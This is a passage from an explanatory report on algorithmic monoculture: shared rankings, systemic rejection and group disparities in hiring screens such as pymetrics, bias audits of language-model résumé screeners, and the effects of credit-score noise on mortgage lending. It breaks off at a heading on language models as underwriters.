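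Lending is harder to classify. Hedden and Raghavan treat it as roughly like hiring, because creditors have a limited amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. The comparison works when money is short and refusing one applicant frees funds for another, but it works less well when a lender has money to spare and approves everyone above a pass mark. The five-lender calculation then applies, and a refusal by all five need not mean a loan for someone else. Most lenders probably fall between these cases, since they can move their pass marks when they have too few or too many borrowers.

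Even in hiring, an applicant who gets an interview at one firm can still interview at others. Suppose ten firms each interview ten of the same 100 applicants and then hire one. If the firms share a ranking, they all interview the same ten people, and the other 90 get no interview. If their rankings are unrelated, only about 35 applicants get none. Ten people find jobs either way. Hedden and Raghavan think an interview that leads to no job has little value beyond some practice and encouragement. People who think every applicant should get a hearing from someone will care more about the difference between 90 and 35.

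Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Both differ from hiring, where candidates compete for limited places. A correct diagnosis for one patient, for example, doesn't use up a place that another patient needed.

### Fair rankings, unequal groups

A fixed number of places can also produce a gap between groups even when no decider is biased. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) studies differential correlation, in which deciders' scores agree more closely for one group than for another.

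Suppose two colleges score applicants from groups A and B, which are the same size. At each college, half of each group clears the pass mark, so an auditor who compared pass rates at either college would find an impact ratio of exactly 1. In group A, a person's score at one college is unrelated to their score at the other. In group B, the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. For bell-curve scores with a pass mark in the middle, the share of a group that fails at both colleges is

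¼ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ 2π

That leaves 25% of A and about 40% of B without a place, so 75% of A and about 60% of B get one, an impact ratio of 0.80. The two groups get into their first-choice colleges at the same rate, and the difference arises among the applicants who don't. Half of those from A clear the second college's pass mark, but only about a fifth of those from B do, because a B applicant who scores low at one college usually scores low at the other.

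A smaller difference in correlation has a modest effect. With correlations of 0.5 and 0.6, the shares without a place are about 33% and 35%, and the impact ratio is 0.97.

Castera and colleagues proved that raising one group's correlation leaves a larger share of that group without a place and a smaller share of every other group, since the total number of places stays the same. They also found that as correlation rises, pass marks fall and more people get into their first-choice college, including people in the group whose correlation rose.

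The disadvantage need not fall on a minority. In one version of the model, each college sees an applicant's true quality plus random error, and adjusts the scores so that both groups are equally represented at every rank. The group that colleges measure more accurately then has the higher correlation, and more of its members end up without a place. Other factors can raise or lower a group's correlation. A standardised test makes scores at different colleges more alike, so a group that submits test results more often will have a higher correlation. In Chile's school admissions, having a sibling at a school raises a child's priority there but not elsewhere, which lowers the correlation. In 2023, this priority went to 21.3% of economically disadvantaged students and 15.6% of the rest.

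The proof assumes that pass marks fall as correlation rises. This is always true with two colleges, but with three it failed by small amounts in 38 of 324 simulated cases. The result is theoretical, so it gives no estimate of the gap in any real market. But it does mean that finding each decider fair in a separate audit doesn't rule out a gap across all of them.

### Why firms might adopt the same rule

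A firm may choose a shared algorithm because it is more accurate than the firm's own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this choice can be sensible for each firm and still leave all of them worse off. Their model does not divide applicants into groups, and the "welfare" in the title means the total value of the people hired.

Two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

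In a small case worked out from their model, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm. Human evaluators and the algorithm both make errors in ranking them. Each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 for a human evaluator and by 2.2 for the algorithm. As a result, a human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

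| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.239 | 1.282 |
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.227 | 1.241 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Yet when both use it, each gets 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 each would get if both kept their own evaluators. If the algorithm mistakenly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas with separate evaluators, one firm may still hire them if the other's evaluator makes that mistake. Both firms overlook the best candidate 12.4% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with separate evaluators, even though the algorithm is better than either evaluator alone.

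Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm will produce this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, either ranking's top candidate must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate. Only some common models of ranking errors meet these conditions, and in one standard model sharing a ranking makes no difference.

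The loss is usually small, about 0.2% in the case above. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms in which the average value falls from .552 to .551. An algorithm that is much more accurate than the evaluators leaves everyone better off. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later showed that when firms choose freely among sources of advice and no candidate has negative value, the best possible total value is at most twice what the firms achieve.

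That limit assumes that any ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A rule that regularly ranks strong members of B below weaker members of A can violate this assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the limit loosens as the violations get worse and disappears if they can be arbitrarily bad. The limit is therefore least reassuring for rules with a strong group bias.

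Hedden and Raghavan expect market forces to help, because a firm that finds good candidates whom everyone else has missed gains an advantage. That incentive fails in the table's example, where a firm's result drops from 1.239 to 1.227 if it returns to its own evaluator while its rival keeps the algorithm. Their argument is stronger where independent information is worth more than it is in this example.

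They also point out that a shared rule can keep the benefit of separate judgements if it combines them. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms picked slightly better people with a shared ranking that averaged every firm's independent estimates than with separate rankings. They did worst with a shared ranking based on a single estimate. Averaging would also cancel unrelated biases, as it does for separate lenders. But someone has to produce the separate estimates, and if they come from 100 hiring managers, the software saves little work.

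Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling objection to be that sharing one record can hinder learning. They simulated people choosing between two options of unknown quality, each person picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people who share one record may stop trying it. Groups with separate records give it several chances, and in the simulations, societies with separate records identified the better option more often. A hiring rule that underrates a group after a few poor early results could go wrong in the same way. However, many platforms deliberately try less certain options, which reduces the risk.

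### Language models that choose alike

Deciders can also become more alike without buying the same product. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, which reported that populations of interacting language models settle on shared conventions with no central coordination. Interaction can therefore raise r in the variance formula after the models are in use. Testing one model on its own might not reveal such a convention.

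Ezaki and colleagues ran a simulated freight market in which 50 software agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chose among 20 haulage companies. On the first day, with the same set of companies on offer, OpenAI's model sent between 34 and 38 of its 50 requests to one company. The other two vendors' models also chose that company most often. The most popular company changed when the researchers generated a new set of companies, so the agents may all have chosen it because its offer was good. Choosing the same good offer isn't evidence of a shared prejudice, and the simulation tested choices among companies rather than social groups.

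The experiment casts doubt on the idea that using several vendors is enough to make decisions independent. Splitting the agents among the three vendors had no clearly detectable effect on market concentration. Ezaki and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when a game rewarded them for differing, while human players learned to differ. If hiring agents behaved like that, employers would be slower to seek out overlooked candidates than Hedden and Raghavan expect. Limited capacity did spread the work in the freight market. Full companies turned requests away and raised their prices, and some of the demand moved to newcomers with no ratings.

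## What do hiring records show?

A job applicant rarely learns why an employer turned them down, and an employer doesn't learn how the same person fared elsewhere. A vendor that screens for many employers can see both. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of one such vendor, pymetrics. They cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data-sharing agreement, pymetrics could have confidential company information removed but could not veto the findings.

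### How pymetrics scores an applicant

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. The software turns their play into a long list of numbers and doesn't use their name, sex or race.

For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in the pymetrics database. An applicant's score, between 0 and 1, reflects how closely their gameplay resembles that of the employees. A score above 0.5 means "recommend", and one below 0.5 means "do not recommend".

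On average, 41.8% of applications end in "do not recommend". The average position attracts 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read, so Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection. They did not see whom the employers hired. Clients also use the scores differently, and some prefer to sort applicants into five bands.

Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days. If someone applies to a second employer within that time, a different model usually scores the same results.

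### One set of records, two results

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for White applicants, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, this gap would correspond to a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations. The gap looks mild partly because the pass mark is lenient. If an employer set the pass mark on the same scores so that only 5% of White applicants passed, the impact ratio would be about 0.73.

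But US guidelines apply the four-fifths test to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if it fell below the four-fifths threshold and chance was an unlikely explanation. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so they tightened the test so that no more than 5% of the positions it flagged were expected to be false alarms. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

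| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 47 of 883 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.87% (39,986) | 14.74% (115,317) |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Missing recommendations | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last row shows how many more recommendations each group would have received at these positions if the software had recommended it at the same rate as the most recommended group. The figure is larger for Asian applicants because pymetrics received far more applications from them. Without the correction for false alarms, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6% instead of 10.62%.

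The 25.87% is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) applies it to people. It also doesn't mean that bias decided the outcome of a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Many of those applicants were recommended, and many of the others would not have been, even at another group's recommendation rate.

### How pooling hides the gap

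Stanford HAI explains that opposite gaps can cancel out when results for different jobs are pooled. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for each of two jobs. For the warehouse job, the software recommends 75% of the Black applicants and 55% of the White applicants. For the finance job, it recommends 30% of the Black applicants and 50% of the White applicants. Across both jobs, it recommends 52.5% of each group, yet the impact ratio for Black applicants to the finance job is 0.60 (30% divided by 50%).

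Only four of the 877 positions in the pymetrics records showed adverse impact on White applicants, while 82 showed it on Black applicants. Pooling the positions therefore seems to understate the disparity more because many positions had no adverse impact on Black applicants than because biases in opposite directions cancelled out. At the 82 positions, the shortfall was about 29 recommendations per 100 Black applications. Averaged over all Black applications, three-quarters of which went to other positions, that same shortfall is about 7 per 100.

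The overall gap here is modest, but a minority of positions have large gaps. This differs from the lending example at the start of the report, in which one small bias applied to everyone. The figure of 29 may be somewhat too high, because the test selects positions with unusually wide gaps and compares each group with whichever group did best there, but even a much smaller figure would be hard to call a slight bias.

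Combining positions can hide adverse impact even within one kind of work. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions by occupation, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87 in management and 0.81 in computing and mathematics, both above the threshold. But about 15% of the management positions and 17% of the computing positions showed adverse impact when examined separately. Architecture and engineering was the exception, with a combined ratio below the threshold, at 0.65, though only eight positions had enough data.

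Gender gaps were much rarer. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact on women, and they received 0.56% of women's applications.

### Where the gap might come from

These figures measure a gap between groups, which need not come from individual bias. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance, so the records can't show how much of the gap an accurate rule would also have produced. Under US law, adverse impact alone can still be enough to start an investigation.

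Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, suspects that the games pick up behaviour that acts as a proxy for race. In an interview with Smith in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), she gave the example of a balloon-popping game that measures risk tolerance. Someone close to poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She also pointed out that the models learn from each firm's current staff, who may not be very diverse. She said the study contains no causal evidence for either explanation.

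The result is more surprising because pymetrics tries to remove such gaps before it releases a model. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. One possible reason is that a model can pass an adverse impact test on the people used to test it but fail on the people who later apply. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

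About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the study probably undercounts the people affected, as Bommasani and colleagues expect. The effect on the rates is less certain. The true impact ratios could be higher or lower if the people who reported their race played the games differently from those who didn't.

Many of the applicants also lived outside the United States. Only 16% gave it as their country of residence, while more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is a convenient benchmark for many of these positions, but it isn't the law where they are located.

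### No recommendation from anyone

The records also allow a test of systemic rejection. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

To see whether 10% is high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated the independence baseline for each person, using the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied to, and averaged the results. A rough version uses the overall rejection rate of 41.8% for every position:

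0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 = 0.031, or about 3%

If a single rule had decided all four applications, the figure would have been 41.8%. The observed 10% is about three times the rough baseline, but much closer to it than to 41.8%. If scores followed a bell curve and every position had the same rejection rate, a correlation of about 0.35 between a person's scores at different positions would produce the observed 10%.

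Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21, received no recommendation. That is far above the rough baseline of 0.02%, but it comes from a small group. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people, of whom roughly 3,600 received no recommendation. Most applicants, 84%, applied only once.

Some of the overlap arises because Pymetrics used 42 of its models for more than one employer. A person who applied to two employers that shared a model could get exactly the same score twice. Few people did, so most of the overlap must have another source. An obvious candidate is that separate models gave similar weight to the same results from the same games.

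Two other factors could explain part of the gap between the rate and the baseline. Employers deciding independently would still have agreed about some applicants, as the lenders in the previous section would have. People also choose how often to apply, and someone who finds a job after two applications usually stops, so those who reach ten probably include many whom employers kept rejecting. That alone would push the rate above the baseline, even if the models were unrelated.

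Bommasani and colleagues report the gap between groups and the overlap in rejections, but they don't report whether Black or Asian applicants were more likely to be rejected everywhere.

### The same people, scored by 495 models

Software gives the same answer to the same input, so researchers can find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. At the request of Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants and obtained usable results for 939 of them. The models scored everyone in the sample, which avoids the problem that rejected people apply more often.

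No one was rejected by all 495 models. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 of them, or about 11%. This is strong evidence that pymetrics did not shut anyone out of every job it screened for.

A real applicant would apply for far fewer than 495 kinds of job, however. If the least successful person had applied to ten positions, each using a model chosen at random from the 495, they would have had about a one-in-three chance of being rejected for all ten. With 25 positions, the chance of being rejected for all of them would still have been about 6%.

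A more realistic version of the simulation limited people to plausible jobs. Each person's list of models included those used for the positions they had applied to, and also those used for other positions that their fellow applicants had applied to. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then drew a fixed number of models at random from each person's list and measured the share of people who received no recommendation. That share first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

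The 15 extra applications are a real burden, but a recommendation only gets someone into the pool that a recruiter considers. The software recommends anyone who scores above 0.5, so when employers share the software, more people can end up with no recruiter considering them, even if the number of jobs is fixed and no more people end up without one.

### Invented applicants at 108 firms

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used data from an experiment on employers that did not all use the same screening vendor. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 invented applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and assigned the other details at random. Any consistent difference in employers' responses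 was therefore due to the names.

Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold. Unlike the pymetrics gap, this gap is direct evidence of individual bias, because the applicants were comparable by design.

The bias was concentrated in a minority of firms. The most biased fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the least biased fifth for under 5%. Kline and colleagues concluded with high confidence that 23 firms discriminated against Black applicants, and those firms accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts.

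The experiment also estimated the mean and spread of bias, called m and s in the previous section. For race, the mean was 2.1 points and the standard deviation between firms was 1.9. Kline and colleagues found no evidence that any firm favoured Black names, so applying widely would reduce a Black applicant's exposure to the worst firms but not cancel the bias. For gender, the standard deviation was 2.7 points, but the mean across all 108 firms was about zero because some favoured men and others favoured women. If every firm used the same rule, other firms' biases would no longer offset any bias in it, though the resulting gap would often be small because most firms showed little gender bias.

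Some of the findings favour standard rules over individual judgement. Racial gaps were smaller at firms with more centralised hiring. Kline and colleagues, who measured centralisation by how many different phone numbers a firm's replies came from, suggest that rules at these firms may replace the discretion of individual staff. The gaps varied little between the companies that hosted the firms' application websites, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 1.9 between firms.

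### Did independent employers reject independently?

Bommasani and colleagues measured systemic rejection in this experiment by treating applications as coming from the same person if they matched on name, age group, degree and several other traits. They counted an application as rejected if the employer made no contact.

| Applications | Rejected everywhere, if independent | Rejected everywhere, observed |
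|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The observed rates are sometimes above the baseline and sometimes below it, and a statistical test found no significant difference. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess in the pymetrics records may be specific to centralised screening.

The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. Real applicants differ in skill and experience. The invented applicants also didn't stop applying when they found a job. A fairer comparison would follow real people who applied to many employers with different screening methods.

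The table also shows that systemic rejection can be common without shared software. After four applications, 29% of the invented applicants had heard from no employer, compared with 10% of pymetrics applicants who had no recommendation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because getting a call is harder than getting a recommendation. A job seeker who hears nothing from four employers can't tell whether they all applied the same rule or whether the chance of a call was low at each one.

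### Language models that read résumés

Pymetrics's models scored games, and the records end in 2022. Employers have since begun using large language models to read applications. Researchers can test these models directly by submitting the same application under different names, as in the experiment on the 108 firms.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US job postings to each of 14 models and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The candidates in each pair differed only in name.

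The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the pairs. It chose only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. The difference, 510 of 24,024 pairs, is 2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 1.6 points in the experiment with human employers, but Kline and colleagues' main figure for that experiment is 2.1, so the model and the employers were almost equally biased. If such a model had screened a million applicants with Black names, about 21,000 fewer would have got an interview than if they had had White names.

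All 13 newer models showed a gap in the opposite direction or no clear gap. The largest racial gap among them, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, came from a small Llama model that Meta released in 2024. The table gives the results for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, favours White names | 1.92, favours men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80, favours women |
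| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favours Black names | 2.12, favours women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67, favours Black names | 0.18, favours women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overcorrected the old bias and later came closer to neutral. Although the newer models came from eight companies, their racial gaps ran in the same direction, so an employer could not rely on using several vendors to cancel them out. But a bias that changes direction between versions is less likely to build up against one group over the years.

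Other audits partly agree with these results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an evaluation by David Rozado that covered 22 models and 70 professions and found a preference for women in nearly all the models. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models rated women more qualified than men with identical résumés and were more willing to hire the women. But the same models recommended lower pay for the women, so the direction of the bias depended on what the models were asked.

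The findings on race conflict more. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. An audit that averaged over both sexes could miss this pattern. Even tests of the same model can give different results. According to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025), one study found extensive racial and gender bias when a version of ChatGPT-3.5 screened résumés. Another study of the same version found neither, but found bias linked to pregnancy and political affiliation.

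The wording of the job advertisement may explain some of the disagreement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* varied that wording in tests of six models that anyone can download. Advertisements that stressed assertiveness and independence lowered women's scores, and wording about cooperation and care partly reversed the effect. Phrases that hinted at a preferred type of person lowered non-White candidates' scores more strongly. The effect was 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-White candidates, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (every comparison goes the same way).

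These effects came mainly from labels that told the model which group a candidate belonged to. Gao and colleagues gave the models only names instead of such labels, and a job title, company and location instead of a full advertisement. An employer that relied on their results could therefore choose a model with no measurable gap, then reintroduce one through the wording of its own advertisement.

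## What happens when lenders share scores and models?

Pymetrics screened applicants for 156 employers. Shared rules are much more widespread in US mortgage lending, where most large lenders start with the same few credit scores and many then run applications through the same underwriting software.

### How a credit score becomes a shared rule

A US credit score predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years. Its makers fit a statistical model to past credit reports, which record how much people owe, how long they have had credit, what kinds of loans they hold and whether they paid on time. Race, sex and income stay out of the model. The model produces a probability of default, δ, which a formula converts into points:

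score = a₁ + a₂ · log(δ ÷ (1 − δ))

The makers choose a₁ and a₂ so that scores typically run from 300 to 850 and a higher score means less risk. Adding a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds of default by the same factor. If 40 more points halve the odds, and one borrower defaults for every ten who repay at a score of 600, the risk of default is 9.1% at 600, 1.7% at 700 and 0.3% at 800. An error of 100 points therefore changes the estimated risk much more lower down the scale than near the top, where it hardly matters.

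FICO, which sells the best-known credit scores, says that more than 90% of top lenders use them. Its main rival is VantageScore, a joint venture of the three big credit bureaus. Mortgage lenders also share the automated underwriting systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy their loans. These systems recommend whether to approve an application.

In a 2021 draft of their study of mortgage decisions, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo noted that lenders often impose tougher standards than the systems whose recommendations they use. Many lenders are therefore likely to reject an applicant who fails the shared test, but they may still disagree about one who passes.

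### Thin records and noisy scores

A score can harm a group without being too low on average. Suppose, in an invented example, that borrowers' true reliability averages 60 in both group A and group B, with a standard deviation of 10. The lender sees only a reading from each person's credit record, which equals the truth plus random error. The typical error is 5 points for A and 11 points for B, whose members have thinner records. Because the lender can see how thin a record is, it pulls uncertain readings closer to the average:

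estimate = 60 + w · (reading − 60), where w = 10² ÷ (10² + error²)

The weight w is 0.80 for A and 0.45 for B. The lender approves everyone whose estimate is above 65.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for a borrower whose true reliability is 70 | 68 | 64.5 |
| Chance that the lender refuses this borrower | 23% | 54% |
| Share of the whole group that the lender approves | 29% | 23% |

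The impact ratio is 0.79, even though the groups are equally reliable and face the same cut-off. If the lender took every reading at face value, it would approve more of B than of A (37% against 33%), but it would still refuse the borrower at 70 twice as often in B as in A (32% against 16%). A lenient cut-off helps B, as it would any group whose scores bunch together. At a cut-off of 55, with the original weights, the lender would approve 77% of B and 71% of A.

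Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked for this pattern in a dataset of US credit reports that covered 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They measured accuracy as the chance that VantageScore 3.0 ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Among mortgage applicants, accuracy was 7% lower for racial and ethnic minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. Accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

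A poor model could also cause such a gap, so Blattner and Nelson trained their own on 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 facts about each. The gap barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or gave the groups equal weight. About half of the gap came from the contents of the files, such as few accounts, past defaults or no mortgage. Most of the rest appeared among people who had never defaulted, possibly because less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

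To estimate the effect on lending, they built a model of the mortgage market. In the model, the error in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making scores equally precise for both groups would have raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing roughly half of the gap with other applicants. For low-income applicants the gain was only 0.8 points, partly because with better scores lenders would also reject some weak borrowers they now approve by mistake.

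The market estimates depend on assuming bell-curve distributions and perfect competition between lenders, so they are less certain than the measured difference in accuracy. Blattner and Nelson also had to infer minority status from names and addresses.

### Mistakes that leave no repayment record

A lender discovers that it approved a bad borrower when the payments stop, but refusing a good borrower leaves no repayment record to reveal the mistake. In the worked example, the lender refuses 54 of every 100 borrowers from B whose true reliability is 70, and it has no data on how they would have repaid.

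Approved borrowers average 70.6 for true reliability in A and 68.9 in B, so B's loans perform slightly worse. A manager who compared only those loans might wrongly conclude that the rule was too generous to B.

A refusal can also keep an applicant's credit file thin, which makes the next score noisier. Blattner and Nelson warn that disparities could persist through this feedback loop, although they did not measure how large the effect is. Other borrowing weakens the loop because it also adds to the file, and more than 90% of the mortgage applicants in their data had at least one loan product on file.

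They also used those other loans to work around the missing records, by checking whether people who had been refused mortgages later fell behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity credit. This works only to the extent that someone who misses a card payment would also have missed a mortgage payment, but among approved applicants the two were highly correlated.

Their other method used bank examinations. Regulators periodically check whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more mortgages there shortly before a check. The extra borrowers are those the bank would normally have narrowly refused. If ten extra loans bring three extra defaults, the default rate among such borrowers is 30%. Blattner and Nelson estimated rates of 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If banks had demanded better prospects from minority applicants, those borrowers should have defaulted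 noticeably less often, so there is no sign here that banks deliberately held them to a higher standard.

### Who gains from a more flexible model?

Machine learning can find patterns that older scoring models miss, but the gains may be uneven. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. It distinguishes greater flexibility, which lets a model fit a curve where an older one fits a straight line, from triangulation, in which a model infers an excluded trait such as race from proxies.

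Flexibility alone can separate two groups. Slides by Fuster and colleagues show the idea with a curve and a line, and simple numbers make it concrete. Let x measure how heavy a borrower's debts are, with an average of 0 in both groups, and let the true risk of default, in per cent, be 4 + 2x + x². If x is spread symmetrically, the best straight line is 4 + 2x + V, where V is the average of x² over all borrowers. Switching from the line to the curve changes a person's predicted risk by

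x² − V

Borrowers near the average gain, and those far from it in either direction lose. Suppose the groups are the same size and x² averages 0.5 in A and 1.5 in B, so V is 1. The old model predicted an average risk of 5% for both groups, while the new one predicts 4.5% for A and 5.5% for B. The new predictions are correct and contain no information about group membership beyond what x provides, but B loses because its members' debts vary more.

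In the mortgage data, Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from machine learning, according to Goldsmith-Pinkham. Still, the predictions by Fuster and colleagues imply that approvals would probably rise in every group, while average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Whether someone welcomes that change may depend on whether they care more about access to a mortgage or its cost.

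Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that their machine-learning model predicted default better than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and that it raised those groups' standing. They attribute this to the model's better performance with low-quality data. Their result is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's finding that new models left the accuracy gap in place, because accuracy can improve for everyone while the gap remains. But Albanesi and Vamossy's result favours replacing the score, while Blattner and Nelson's favours improving the records.

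### Hundredths of a percentage point

Lenders also decide what a loan costs. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied mortgages backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac or insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). These bodies bear most of the loss if a borrower defaults, so the lender has little reason to charge borrowers of equal risk different rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher interest rates than white borrowers of equal risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total.

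Slides from 2019 by Bartlett and colleagues show how such sums arise. One basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point, costs minority borrowers $160 million a year, which implies about $1.6 trillion of mortgage debt:

$1.6 trillion × 0.0001 = $160 million

Dividing $450 million by $160 million gives an average of about 2.8 basis points across all that debt. The study covered only some types of mortgage, so the gap on those loans was probably wider. At 2.8 basis points, a household with a $200,000 mortgage would pay $56 more a year, too little for most borrowers to notice.

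Whether the $450 million measures discrimination depends on what else borrowers paid. US borrowers can buy "discount points", which means paying upfront for a lower rate. On a $200,000 loan, one point costs $2,000. If it lowers the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, it saves about $500 in the first year. A borrower who doesn't buy the point pays a higher rate than one who does, even if the lender offers everyone the same choice.

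Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, had data on interest rates, points and fees together. They also found racial and ethnic gaps in rates, but differences in points offset those gaps, and total fees did not differ. Minority and white borrowers faced identical schedules of rates and points but chose different combinations. This is a serious challenge to treating a gap in rates as a gap in price. It does not explain why the choices differed, though one possible reason is that minority borrowers had less cash at hand.

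The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, measured the gap over time between similarly qualified borrowers in majority Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods and those in majority white ones. The gap peaked in 2004, during the subprime boom, at 19 basis points for home purchases and 23 for refinancing. It fell sharply in 2023.

### Software and loan officers

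Part of the case for automated lending is that loan officers can be biased too. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reports that the 2019 working paper by Bartlett's team found that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often, while algorithmic lenders did not. The abstract of the published version omits that result and compares prices instead, where the benefit of automation varied by loan type and period. Online lenders' rate gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

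More recent evidence suggests that human bias affects approvals less than many people assumed. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential application data that included the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. These systems don't use race, but they approved minority applicants less often, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means or the property's value. Observable risk explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of the remaining one or two percentage points.

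That is good evidence against large-scale unequal treatment of applicants with the same file, but it is less informative about the file itself. Comparing applicants with equal credit scores takes the scores as given, so any harm from a noisy score counts as a difference in risk.

### Language models as underwriters

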